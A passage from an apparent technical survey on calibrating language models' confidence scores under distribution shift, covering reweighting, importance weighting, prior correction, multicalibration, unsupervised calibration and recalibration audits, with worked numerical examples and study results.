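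Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence, since this lowered ECE, but the design of their main experiment favours this method. They asked about all four options for each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and the model would not have chosen most of them itself. Confidence across the four options should add up to 100%, but the total averaged between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own. Almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration here. The method also reduced average ECE on the other three tests, by 0.06 to 0.18, but it could make a model underconfident if most of its answers are right.

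A model's confidence in an answer seems to depend more on who appears to have written it than on whether the model really produced it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* placed different wrong answers in the model's own turn and asked for a probability. The models were only 4.4 points more confident in their own wrong answers than in another model's wrong answers to the same questions. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and questions.

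Both effects matter for a team that calibrates a model on its own answers and then uses it to check other people's work. The wording of an answer can also affect the model's confidence. On TriviaQA, stated confidence was 11 points higher for the standard form of a correct answer than for the first alternative on the dataset's list.

### Reasoning and retrieval

The meaning of a score can also depend on the task. *Confidence is Not Universal*, from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, reports on training models to state calibrated confidence. The researchers found two families of tasks, one that mainly requires reasoning and one that mainly requires retrieving or copying information. Training on tasks in one family carried over to other tasks in that family but made both calibration and accuracy worse on the other family.

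They attribute this to two kinds of uncertainty, about whether the reasoning is sound and about whether the model has found the right evidence. When they trained models to treat these separately, the benefits carried over between the families again. A team that calibrates one overall score on mathematics problems therefore has little reason to trust that score when the model is finding facts in documents.

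*LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reports a similar divide, using classifiers trained on features of the reasoning that models write when they judge their own confidence. Classifiers trained on one mathematics benchmark and tested on another had AUROCs of 0.64 and 0.68, but those moved between calculation and factual recall did no better than chance. A narrower range of difficulty can also lower AUROC, but it probably doesn't explain the chance-level results, because classifiers trained and tested on the same benchmark had AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.77. Comparing a transferred classifier with one trained on the new benchmark is the same check as refitting a medical model.

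The divide may arise because models sound less sure when their reasoning goes wrong than when they invent a fact. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) sorted failures by type and found that confidence was highest in hallucinated answers, averaging 0.76 after the model had reasoned, and lowest in reasoning failures. High confidence would then be a better sign of a correct answer on a reasoning task than on a recall task.

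A difference in ECE between benchmarks is weaker evidence that a score's meaning has changed. *BAS* (2026) reports that leading models had almost no calibration error on the medical licensing questions in MedQA but were severely overconfident in harder settings. A harder mix of questions could produce that pattern even if a score meant the same thing for a given kind of question.

The benefits of training can also be specific to how researchers ask about confidence. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, training models to state their confidence in single answers did not help them say which of two questions they were more confident about, and training on the comparison task did not help them state confidence in single answers. Training on both tasks lowered ECE on three unfamiliar datasets by 0.04 and raised AUROC by 0.03, compared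 with training on only one.

### Phrases such as "fairly certain"

Models often express confidence in words instead of numbers. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (Liu, Zong and colleagues, 2025) gives each phrase a value equal to the percentage of answers containing it that were right. For example, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" in 31 answers to a set of yes-or-no questions and was right in 20 of them, so the phrase had a value of 65% on that set.

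Liu and colleagues tested seven models on seven datasets, including mathematics, medicine and law. ECE averaged 0.08 when they used phrase values from one part of a dataset to predict accuracy on another part, and 0.18 when they used values from a different dataset. Asking the models for a number gave an ECE of 0.17. The lower error within a dataset doesn't show that words are better than numbers there, because they had calibrated the phrases on graded answers but took the numbers at face value.

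Difficulty could explain much of the increase from 0.08 to 0.18. The accuracy of answers given with a particular phrase tended to rise and fall with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset, with an average correlation of 0.76. If a model says "fairly certain" as often on hard questions as on easy ones, answers with that phrase will be correct less often on a harder dataset.

Ranking the phrases by reliability is more informative, because a pure label shift would leave the ranking the same on every dataset. The average rank correlation between datasets was only 0.21. Some of the disorder is chance, because Liu and colleagues included phrases that a model had used as few as ten times. Requiring at least 100 uses left the correlation at 0.21, but the remaining phrases were closer together in accuracy, so smaller changes in accuracy could reorder them.

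Pure label shift is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the mix of questions that receive a given confidence score may still change without the score showing it. For example, a model might say "probably" mostly about obscure facts in one dataset and mostly about simple arithmetic in another.

### Moving a predictor to a new agent

The relation can also change when a different system does the work. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (Cao, 2026) studies a predictor that watches coding agents, models that work through programming tasks in many steps. To save money, the predictor stops a run once it is at least 95% confident that the agent will succeed or fail. The data covered 4,989 runs by ten agents on the same 500 tasks from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Cao trained the predictor on nine agents at a time and tested it on the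 tenth.

Predictions of success carried over well on average, with confidence only 2 percentage points too high. The largest error was for GPT-5 mini, where the predictor stopped 235 runs with an average confidence of 97% that they would succeed, but only 78% did.

Agents differ in how often they succeed, so Cao applied the label-shift adjustment using each new agent's true success rate. This reduced the gap for GPT-5 mini only slightly, from 0.19 to 0.14. For predictions of failure, the average gap fell from 0.106 to 0.042, but almost all of the improvement came from Gemini 3 Pro. All of that agent's runs had succeeded, so all 25 predictions that it would fail were wrong.

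Cao then left two agents at a time out of training, so that the same predictor scored both. The median difference between two agents' adjusted gaps was 0.018 for success and 0.039 for failure, both below the 0.05 minimum Cao had set in advance for calling the problem broad. But two of the 20 combinations of agent and outcome had large errors that persisted when the training agents changed: success for GPT-5 mini, with a median gap of 0.138, and failure for Claude Opus 4.6, with a median gap of 0.111.

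Those repeated tests all used the same runs of the two agents, so they don't provide independent confirmation. Picking the worst cases out of 20 also tends to exaggerate them, although the 95% interval for GPT-5 mini, 0.117 to 0.159, is far from zero. Results on a second benchmark, TerminalBench, were inconclusive. The predictor's confidence that GPT-5 mini would succeed there never reached 95%, and the gap for Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.06, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.26.

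Giving every agent the same tasks also doesn't fully control the case mix. Cao measured calibration only on runs that the predictor stopped, and one agent's stopped runs could involve harder tasks than another's. Still, the results suggest that a small average gap is not enough to make a threshold safe for a particular new agent.

### Training that carries over to new tasks

Some training methods improve calibration even on tasks not included in the training. *CALIBER*, from Cohere Labs, trains a model to state its confidence twice. The model gives the first number before it reasons, and is rewarded for matching its success rate across attempts at that problem. It gives the second after it answers, and is rewarded for matching whether that answer is right.

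The researchers trained two models, with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on 30,000 mathematics problems. They then tested the second number on new mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions (GPQA), and factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The table compares ECE after *CALIBER* with ECE after training that rewarded only correct answers.

| Test | Model size | Accuracy with *CALIBER* | ECE, correctness training | ECE, *CALIBER* |
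|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 7B | 78% | 0.211 | 0.028 |
| | 30B | 82% | 0.162 | 0.022 |
| GPQA | 7B | 38% | 0.609 | 0.093 |
| | 30B | 58% | 0.400 | 0.025 |
| TriviaQA | 7B | 63% | 0.317 | 0.082 |
| | 30B | 57% | 0.418 | 0.111 |
| SimpleQA | 7B | 5% | 0.789 | 0.296 |
| | 30B | 5% | 0.942 | 0.399 |

The training used only mathematics, so the improvement on TriviaQA is evidence against a strict divide between reasoning and recall. Matching each number to the right target seems to help mainly on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers swapped the two targets, ECE rose on all three unfamiliar datasets for both models (from 0.296 to 0.529 for the smaller model on SimpleQA). On new mathematics problems, the swapped version of the smaller model was slightly better calibrated.

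Better calibration didn't always improve failure prediction. After calibration training, the smaller model's ECE on GPQA fell from 0.419 to 0.093, but its AUROC barely changed, from 0.584 to 0.585. The model seems to have learned to give lower confidence scores on such questions in general, without the scores getting better at separating its wrong answers from its right ones.

SimpleQA was much harder. The smaller model got only 5% of the questions right, so an ECE of 0.296 implies an average confidence of roughly 25% to 35%. That is far better than after ordinary training, but a team that relied on the stated confidence would still expect at least five times as many right answers as it got. For the larger model, one of the simpler methods tested had a lower ECE than *CALIBER*, 0.374, but was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

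Some changes also leave calibration largely intact without special training. *Beyond Calibration* tested models on tasks translated into an underrepresented language, which changes the wording but keeps the subject. Calibration changed only slightly for GPT-5.4. It got somewhat worse for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on factual recall, but most of the differences in ECE were within the margin of error.

### Separating the two causes

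A team that finds a different calibration curve in use can test how much of the difference comes from the mix of questions. It grades answers from the benchmark and from use, groups them by topic and difficulty, and compares accuracy at the same score within each group. It then reweights the benchmark's groups to match the users' mix. Only the difference that remains after reweighting may be conditional shift.

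In the example at the start of this section, accuracy at a score of 0.8 fell from 80% on the benchmark to 45% in use. Reweighting the easy and hard questions predicts 60%, so the change in mix accounts for 20 of the 35 percentage points. The other 15 come from the hard questions, where accuracy at that score fell from 50% to 30%.

De Jong, Hoogland and colleagues propose a related method for medical models in *Propensity-based standardization to enhance the validation and interpretation of prediction model discrimination*. The method standardises patient samples to a common target population, so that differences in case mix don't obscure whether the model itself works as well in a new setting. A similar control matters when comparing language models. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* that calibration rankings can reverse when accuracy is held equal.

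The team has to measure difficulty in a way that the suspected change can't affect. For example, it could run every question several times with the benchmark's prompt and tools, and use the share of wrong answers. If it measured difficulty under the conditions of use instead, a question that had become harder without web search would move to a harder group, and the comparison would hide the change.

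If the team suspects the prompt, the tools or the apparent author of the answer, a direct experiment is better than matching. The team can run the same questions under both conditions, which keeps the mix of questions identical. This isn't possible when the suspected cause is that users' questions differ from the benchmark's.

Matching also can't account for features that nobody recorded. Suppose the hard questions with a score of 0.8 are of two types, and the model gets 70% of the first type right and 30% of the second. If the benchmark has equal numbers of each, accuracy on its hard questions is 50%. If users ask only the second type, accuracy falls to 30%, as in the example, although the model's accuracy on each type hasn't changed.

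Nieboer and colleagues describe a check that fits a model to predict which population each case came from. If the model can still distinguish benchmark questions from users' questions within a group, the mix of questions in that group differs between the two populations, though the difference may not affect accuracy. Once the team identifies and records the feature responsible, it can reweight for that feature too. Until then, it has to treat the remaining 15 points like a conditional shift and rely on graded answers from its own users.

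## Correcting benchmark results by reweighting and recalibration

Grading answers from real use is slow and expensive, so a team may try to predict calibration in use from the benchmark answers it has already graded. There are several methods for this, which differ in what the team must know about its users' questions and in what must stay the same between the benchmark and use.

| Correction | What the team needs from use | What has to stay the same |
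|---|---|---|
| Reweighting by stratum | The share of each topic or difficulty level | Accuracy at each score within a stratum |
| Importance weighting | Ungraded questions | Accuracy on each question |
| Prior correction | Scores of ungraded answers | How right answers score, and how wrong ones do |
| Multicalibration | The groups each question belongs to | Accuracy at each score within a group |
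| Recalibration | Graded answers | Nothing, if the graded sample represents current use |

### Reweighting by topic or difficulty

To reweight a benchmark, a team sorts both its questions and the users' questions into strata, such as topics or levels of difficulty. Each benchmark answer then gets a weight:

weight = stratum's share of users' questions ÷ stratum's share of the benchmark.

The corrected accuracy at a given confidence score is the total weight of the correct answers with that score divided by the total weight of all answers with that score.

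Suppose a benchmark has 900 hard questions and 100 easy ones, but only 10% of users' questions are hard. Each hard question gets a weight of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.11, and each easy one gets 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. The model from the earlier example gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right. Reweighting corrects its results for the users' mix, raising its overall accuracy from 54% to 86% and its accuracy at a score of 0.8 from 60% to 89%.

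The corrected figures depend almost entirely on the 100 easy questions, though, so they are less precise than a benchmark of 1,000 questions would suggest. The usual measure of this loss is

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights.

Here the effective sample size is 1,000² ÷ 8,111, or about 123, so the reweighted benchmark is roughly as informative as 123 equally weighted questions. The 300 answers with a score of 0.8 are about as informative as 81 equally weighted ones. The 95% margin of error on the corrected overall accuracy is about 5 percentage points, whereas 1,000 questions in the users' proportions would have given a margin of about 2.

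The same weights turn an ordinary benchmark average into a deployment-weighted score, in which each kind of question counts in proportion to its share of use. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect the two scores to differ. In its analogy, the pylons of a bridge stand for tasks the model knows how to do, and errors are largest in the middle of long spans. If the bridge has equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, the average span is 5 metres. But a person crossing it spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average span length, weighted by distance walked, is 6.8 metres. A benchmark that counts every span once would therefore understate the errors that users meet. This assumes that users' tasks are spread evenly along the bridge. If people mostly ask about subjects the model knows well, the benchmark could overstate the errors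 instead.

In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) tried several ways of weighting the questions in four benchmarks. Changing the weights moved models' scores by as much as 10% and their ranks by as much as five places out of 14. None of the weights came from real traffic, so the results show how sensitive benchmark scores are to weighting but can't identify the right weights.

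A team may know only rough averages for its users, as Bertsimas and colleagues did when they built models of cancer recurrence. They simulated a distribution of risk from the average and spread reported in a meta-analysis, then weighted their patients so that the share in each band of predicted risk matched it. They used the weights to train new models rather than correct old results. Calibration at other hospitals improved in most settings, most clearly for patients from all the outside hospitals combined, and discrimination hardly changed.

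Reweighting can't correct for the conditional shifts described earlier, or for kinds of questions missing from the benchmark. It also can't add information to a poor confidence score, as She and colleagues found with their specialist medical questions.

### Estimating difficulty before grading

Sorting questions by difficulty is harder than sorting them by topic, because the obvious evidence of difficulty is whether the model got the question right, and using that evidence makes the correction circular. If a team labels every question the model missed "hard" and the rest "easy", accuracy is 0% on hard questions and 100% on easy ones, so the reweighted accuracy equals the share of easy questions the team assumed.

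Judging a question's difficulty even partly by the graded answer also distorts the results. Suppose a model has an even chance of getting each question right and answers every question twice. The team grades the first answer for its calibration curve, and sorts questions by how many of the two answers were right. Accuracy on the first answer is then 100% for questions with two right answers, 50% for those with one and 0% for those with none, although all the questions are equally difficult. Sorting by the second answer alone would have given 50% accuracy in both groups.

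Results from other models avoid this problem. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, estimated the difficulty of questions in 25 benchmarks with an item-response model, a method from educational testing. For most of the benchmarks they used 12 language models with between 1.7 and 397 billion parameters, and up to 32 attempts per question. In its simplest form, the item-response model is

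P(model gets the question right) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(ability − question difficulty))).

A model with an ability of 1 would get a question with a difficulty of 0 right 73% of the time, and a question with a difficulty of 2 right 27% of the time. Once a team has estimated a new model's ability from its benchmark results, it can use the formula to predict the model's chance of answering each question correctly.

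Sun and colleagues prefer the item-response model's estimate of difficulty to a plain failure rate because it accounts for the ability of the models that fail a question. But if every model has answered every question, the simplest form of the item-response model ranks the questions in the same order as the failure rate. The main advantages of the item-response model are that it puts questions answered by different models on a common scale and allows predictions for a new model.

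The formula also ranks the questions in the same order for every model. A model that is unusually weak in one language would get more questions in that language wrong than the formula predicts, so the team should also stratify by language. Users' questions have no answer key, so the team can't grade even other models' answers to them. It would have to predict each question's difficulty from the text or use a substitute, such as how often several models disagree.

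Sun and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a different mix of difficulties can change a comparison between two models:

change in one model's lead ≤ L × distance between the two mixes.

The distance is how far, on average, questions would have to move along a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 to turn one mix into the other. L is the fastest rate at which the gap between the two models changes along that scale. If L is 0.5 and the distance is 0.1, the lead can change by at most 5 percentage points, so a lead larger than that can't reverse. The bound is for accuracy, but the same argument would apply to any measure averaged over questions, such as the Brier score.

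Ten of the 25 benchmarks had a distance of at least 0.1 from an even spread of difficulties. Sun and colleagues use an even spread as a neutral target when nothing is known about users, not as a forecast of what they will ask. They also rescale the difficulties in each benchmark to that benchmark's own range, so a benchmark with only very hard questions could still look evenly spread.

Some benchmarks had no questions across wide ranges of the difficulty scale. Sun and colleagues rewrote existing questions to try to fill these gaps. Adding three questions to a benchmark cut the combined width of its three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

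### Weights from a classifier

Importance weighting doesn't require the team to choose strata. The team trains a classifier to distinguish benchmark questions from users' questions and gives each benchmark question its own weight. If the classifier saw equal numbers of both and gives a question a probability c of coming from users, then

weight = c ÷ (1 − c).

A benchmark question with c = 0.8 looks four times as common in use as on the benchmark, so it gets a weight of 4. One with c = 0.2 gets a weight of 0.25.

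If the weights are exactly right, the weighted average Brier score of any recalibration map on the benchmark equals its ordinary average Brier score in use (Afrin and Shihab, 2026, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*). A team could therefore choose the best map for its users without grading any answers to their questions. This requires that the shift between benchmark and use be a covariate shift, and that every kind of question users ask also occur on the benchmark.

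The second condition is hard to meet. Kaur found that prompts from two safety benchmarks had little in common with real queries, and the less a benchmark overlaps with real queries, the fewer of its questions receive substantial weight. Importance weighting works only if the classifier confuses some benchmark questions with users' questions. If it can always tell the two apart, no benchmark question resembles what users ask.

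Afrin and Shihab tested the method on language models acting as judges, which give a probability that another model's answer is correct. They first used real judges' scores to construct an artificial shift where weighting should help. Weighting reduced the average Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256, about as much as the true weights did (0.257). But when they moved from one real task to another, such as from school mathematics to summarising conversations, weighting left the average Brier score at 0.362.

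The reason was a lack of overlap between the tasks. The classifier used the words and word pairs in each question, and it separated the two tasks almost perfectly, with a median AUROC of 1.0. Since every question from the original task looked equally unlike the new one, all of them got nearly the same weight, and the median effective sample size was 23.9 out of 24. A high effective sample size shows that the result isn't dominated by a few answers, but it can also mean that the weights have no effect.

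A classifier that compared meaning rather than words might have found more overlap. Two question sets from the same service in different months would also overlap far more than mathematics and summaries do.

### Estimating the new accuracy from the scores

Prior correction needs only the confidence scores from use, not the text of the questions. It assumes label shift, so the team can compute the new calibration curve from the label-shift formula given earlier once they know the new overall accuracy.

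Saerens and colleagues showed in 2002 how to estimate that accuracy without labels. The team starts with the benchmark's accuracy as its estimate and uses the label-shift formula to adjust every user's score as if that estimate were correct. It then averages the adjusted scores to get a new estimate, and repeats the adjusting and averaging until the estimate stops changing.

In the example with scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the model gets 70% of answers right on the balanced benchmark, and half of its answers score 0.8. Suppose a true label shift reduces accuracy to 50%. The share of answers scoring 0.8 then falls to 45%. The procedure recovers the 50% accuracy from that share alone and corrects the two scores to 0.63 and 0.39.

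The result is very different if users ask harder questions. With 10% easy questions, the share of answers scoring 0.8 is lower than any label shift could make it, so the estimated accuracy keeps falling towards zero, although the true accuracy is 54%. With 90% easy questions, the estimate rises towards 100%, although the true accuracy is 86%.

Even under a true label shift, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in the share when the score only weakly separates correct answers from incorrect ones. In this example, the share rises only from 33% to 57% as accuracy goes from 0% to 100%, so an error of one percentage point in the share moves the estimated accuracy by about four points.

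Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, tested the procedure on models that assign a probability to each of a fixed set of options. The main one was Jev, a commercial model. They resampled five test sets to simulate 50 mixes of the options, such as positive, neutral and negative financial news, rather than mixes of right and wrong answers.

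Jev has no training data for these tasks to supply the starting mix, so Iqbal and colleagues used its average prediction on a separate set of examples, which requires no labels. The correction lowered ECE by 2.7 percentage points on financial news and 1.8 on hate speech, the two datasets where Jev was worst calibrated. It made no statistically clear difference on the other three.

Recalibrating on labelled examples helped much more than correcting for the changed mix alone. In a larger set of simulated mixes, Jev's ECE on hate speech averaged 0.271 with neither step, 0.254 with the correction, and 0.071 with both. Most of the error was there before the mix changed, so correcting only for the change could not remove it.

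Starting the procedure from the true label mix made calibration worse. On financial news, it raised ECE from 0.107 to 0.172, while starting from Jev's average prediction lowered ECE to 0.089. Iqbal and colleagues explain that the procedure treats any difference between the starting point and the model's average prediction as a change in the mix. Jev predicted "neutral" too rarely, so when the procedure started from the true mix, it treated this bias as a change in the mix.

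The study also measured the error rate among answers accepted at a fixed confidence threshold. For Jev on financial news, the average rate rose only from 20.5% to 20.9% across 200 simulated label mixes. But on hate speech, a single mix could raise the error rate by up to 22 percentage points. Iqbal and colleagues point out that their experiments are an optimistic test of prior correction because their resampling guarantees a pure label shift.

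### Calibration within many groups

Multicalibration, the safeguard mentioned earlier for when nobody knows how the mix will change, requires that, for every score s and every group g in a chosen list,

P(correct | score = s, question in g) = s.

The groups can overlap, so one question can count as mathematics, as school-level and as ambiguous.

*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) applied this to question answering. It grouped questions either by clustering those with similar meanings or by having a language model answer yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it requires at least high-school knowledge. The basic algorithm finds the combination of group and score with the largest error, taking into account how many questions it contains, shifts the scores there to match the observed accuracy, and repeats until no large error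 remains.

Their guarantee covers only questions distributed like the calibration data, but calibration within groups also protects against some changes in the mix of questions. Suppose each question's weight in the new population is the sum of a fixed amount for each group it belongs to, such as 2 for mathematics plus 0.5 for school-level. At a score of s, the average error in the new population is then a weighted sum of the average errors within those groups. Calibration within groups makes each of those averages zero, so the total is also zero, whatever the amounts. The theorem from *Multicalibration Boosting* described earlier extends this result to weights that are only approximately such a sum.

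The protection doesn't cover combinations of groups that are missing from the list. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of long and short questions on mathematics and on other subjects, and the model's accuracy at a score of 0.7 is as follows.

| | Long | Short |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 60% | 80% |
| Other subjects | 80% | 60% |

Accuracy is 70% for mathematics, other subjects, long questions and short questions, so the score is calibrated in all four groups. But if users ask only long mathematics questions, the score is 10 percentage points too high. To prevent this, the team would have to include long mathematics questions as a separate group.

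More groups require more graded answers. With 20 separate groups and ten levels of confidence, 1,000 graded answers leave an average of five for each combination, far too few to estimate accuracy. The basic algorithm overfit in Detommaso and colleagues' experiments. On TruthfulQA its Brier score was 0.305, worse than the 0.204 for an ordinary rescaling that ignored groups. They therefore developed a version that adjusts larger sets of answers at a time and stops when results on held-out data no longer improve. This version scored 0.202.

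They also measured calibration in 16 subject areas of MMLU, averaging over four small models. With the improved version, the mean squared calibration error fell from 0.126 to 0.009 in law and from 0.149 to 0.024 in security. Ordinary rescaling would have achieved much of this reduction. Averaged over the 16 areas, the error was 0.091 before calibration, 0.027 after ordinary rescaling and 0.023 after multicalibration. The groups used for calibration were not the subject areas, which may have limited the benefit. They also used the same mix of questions for calibration and testing, so they didn't measure how well the scores stay calibrated when the mix changes.

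### Why unlabelled questions are not enough

All the methods so far rely on an assumption about what stays the same, and Afrin and Shihab prove that some assumption is unavoidable. If all users' questions look alike and every answer gets the same score, 25% of the answers could be right in one possible world and 75% in another. A method given only graded benchmark answers and ungraded answers from use has the same data in both worlds, so it must produce the same corrected score. A score of 0.5 would be wrong by 0.25 in both, and any other score would be wrong by more in one of them. So no such method can guarantee a calibration error below 0.25.

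The proof rules out a guarantee, but a method can still work well if its assumption is approximately true. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) assumes that a model's answers agree about as often as they are right. Its method, BASC, generates two answers to each ungraded question and records whether they match. It then fits a function that maps the first answer's confidence score to the rate of agreement. In use, the model needs to answer each question only once.

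Because BASC needs no labels, a team can fit it on its users' questions instead of transferring a correction from the benchmark. Zollo and colleagues tested it on 36 combinations of models and question sets, with 400 calibration questions for each. The next table gives the average ECE of the whole response's average token probability before and after BASC. It also gives the average ECE for a version of the method that trained and calibrated a score on graded answers.

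| | Before | After BASC | With graded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.102 | 0.045 | 0.038 |
| Question answering | 0.293 | 0.094 | 0.064 |

BASC came close to the labelled method on mathematics but less so on question answering. Its formal guarantee covers only agreement. At any score,

gap between accuracy and score ≤ gap between agreement and score + gap between accuracy and agreement.

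BASC reduces the gap between agreement and score but does not affect the gap between accuracy and agreement. If a misconception leads a model to give the same wrong answer in nine out of ten attempts at a question, agreement on that answer is about 0.9 and its accuracy is zero. Such questions could be more common among users than on the benchmark, and no one could tell from the ungraded data.

The fitted map also can't be relied on for a different set of questions. When Zollo and colleagues fitted BASC to token probabilities on one set of mathematics questions and applied it to another, average ECE was 0.140, worse than the 0.101 without correction. A version that first learned a new score from the model's internal activations had an average ECE of 0.095.

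### Recalibrating on a few graded answers

A team with some graded answers from its users can fit a new recalibration map. The simplest common choice is temperature scaling, which has one adjustable number, T:

logit of new score = logit of old score ÷ T.

A T above 1 pulls all scores towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them towards 0 and 1. Platt scaling has two adjustable numbers, a and b:

logit of new score = a × logit of old score + b.

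The extra number b lets Platt scaling raise or lower all the scores together, so it can correct for a change in overall accuracy that temperature scaling can't.

One service may need several recalibration maps because its users ask about different subjects. To avoid collecting labels for each map, *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) proposes training a second model that takes a few ungraded questions, such as the first ones in a user's session, and produces a map for questions of that kind. If the session starts with abstract algebra, the map adjusts the scores for how well the language model answers abstract algebra questions. The second model is trained on labeled questions from other subjects or mixtures of subjects, so the method depends on the new questions resembling some of that training data.

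### An audit on eight tasks

Afrin and Shihab's September 2026 audit compared several of these corrections on the same data. It used 13 judge models and eight tasks, including school mathematics, reading comprehension, summaries and code. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and another model's answer, and rated that answer's correctness from 0 to 1. In each transfer, the researchers fitted a correction for one judge on one task and tested it on another task.

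The 1,176 transfers include a primary set of 448, which used eight judges with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Another 224 used four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, 56 used Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 448 repeated the primary set with answers from a different model. The table covers the primary set. A correction does harm if it gives a worse Brier score on the new task than the raw scores do.

| Correction | Labels from the new task | Average change in Brier score | Transfers harmed |
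|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0 | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on all seven other tasks | 0 | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling | 0 | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | 0 | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling with prior correction | 0 | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 16 | −0.136 | 12% |

Prior correction was the only method that made scores worse on average. It had cut the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214 on an artificial label shift, so the differences between real tasks were evidently not label shifts. It also used only 16 ungraded scores from each new task, which is very few for such a sensitive estimate.

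Afrin and Shihab compare the 34% harm rate of Platt scaling with the 9% rate of temperature scaling on 16 labels from the new task, but the two results differ in both labels and method. With temperature scaling, the new labels reduced the harm rate only from 13% (95% interval 2% to 26%) to 9% (0% to 24%), and the intervals overlap almost entirely. With Platt scaling, the new labels reduced it much more, from 34% to 12%.

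Platt scaling's extra parameter probably explains the difference. In 20% of the fits on the original task, the slope a was close to zero, so the map gave nearly every answer the same score, roughly the judge's accuracy on that task. If that accuracy was 95% and the accuracy on the new task was 20%, the map would assign about 95% confidence to answers that were right only 20% of the time. Temperature scaling can't fail this way because it doesn't learn the overall accuracy.

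The raw scores were also so poor that almost any method of making them less extreme improved them. Their average Brier score was 0.414, while giving every answer a score of 0.5 would have produced 0.25. Temperature scaling with 16 labels reduced the average to 0.243, barely better than the constant score, so much of the benefit must have come from moving extreme scores towards 0.5.

The results for the better judges are therefore stronger evidence for using labels from the new task than the headline comparison is. For the four judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the raw Brier score averaged 0.299. Platt scaling fitted on another task did harm in 55% of transfers, while fitting it on 16 labels from the new task lowered the average to 0.181. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Platt scaling from another task raised the Brier score from 0.232 to 0.284, while 16 labels from the new task lowered it to 0.180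 and did no harm in any transfer. The Claude results are more limited because they come from a single judge.

Sixteen graded answers may be too few when the raw scores are already fairly good. In the easy-and-hard example, answers with a score of 0.8 are right 60% of the time on the harder mix, so the score is off by 20 percentage points. About five of the 16 answers would have that score, and an accuracy estimated from five answers has a standard error of 22 points. Replacing the score with that estimate would typically be no better than keeping the score. With 160 graded answers, the standard error would be about 7 points.

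The audit has other limits. Each task had only 40 answers, 24 of them used for testing, so any single transfer result is noisy. The models that wrote the answers had 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, and all the tasks were in English. Two tasks had no reliable answer key. For the summaries, a simple word-overlap rule agreed with the study's labels only 32.5% of the time. The judges also saw a reference answer and rated answers they had not written, whereas a confidence score usually describes a model's own answer with no reference available. The ranking of methods largely held in the repeat with different answers, where the harm rates were 5% for temperature scaling with 16 labels, 24% for Platt scaling without them and 59% for prior correction.

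Recalibrated scores also need a new threshold. When Afrin and Shihab applied Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks but kept accepting answers at 0.5 or above, coverage fell from 74% to 37%, and the decisions got worse by their measure.

### Detecting a failed transfer

Afrin and Shihab found that the gap between accuracy in use and accuracy on the benchmark only weakly predicted how badly Platt scaling transferred, so it is a weak basis for deciding to skip recalibration. The correlation was 0.25 in the primary set (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55) and 0.09 in the repeat.

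They also give an example of why the gap can't be sufficient. Suppose half of a judge's scores are 0.25 and half are 0.75, and both are calibrated on the original task. They stay calibrated on one new task, but on another, answers scored 0.25 are right 75% of the time and answers scored 0.75 are right 25% of the time. Accuracy is 50% on all three tasks, but calibration error is 0 on the first new task and 0.5 on the second.

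A large gap can still prove that something is wrong, if confidence hasn't moved with accuracy. For scores whose average matches accuracy on the benchmark,

calibration error in use ≥ change in accuracy − change in mean confidence,

with both changes taken as absolute values. In the easy-and-hard example, accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on the harder mix and mean confidence by 4. Calibration error had to be at least 0.12, which is exactly what it was.

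Afrin and Shihab subtracted a margin for sampling error from this bound to get a formal certificate of failure. The certificate is reliable when it reports a failure, but it rarely reports one. On simulated data with 1,024 graded answers per task, it detected only 13% of the maps whose calibration error exceeded 0.10, and with 256 or fewer answers per task it detected none.

The detection rate is low partly because of how the certificate works. It compares four averages, two from each task, and allows for an error in each, counting one of those errors more than once. With 1,024 answers per task, the margins add up to about 0.33, so the observed discrepancy would have to exceed 0.43 to prove an error above 0.10. A team with graded answers from its users can do this check without the benchmark by comparing the answers' accuracy with their mean confidence. By the same formula, the margin would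 be about 0.11.

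## Evaluation designs that sample real use

A team that grades answers from its own users can still get misleading results if it chooses the answers badly. Medical researchers face the same problem when they choose patients for a study of a diagnostic test. They prefer to enrol consecutive patients from the population in which doctors would use the test, and to give every one of them the reference standard. The urine dipstick study followed this design.

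The cheaper alternative is a case-control study, in which researchers recruit sick and healthy people separately. Because they set the prevalence, the results can't show how likely the disease is before or after a test, as *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* points out. These studies also tend to include mostly clear-cut cases, which leads to the spectrum bias described earlier.

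### How much separate recruitment inflates accuracy

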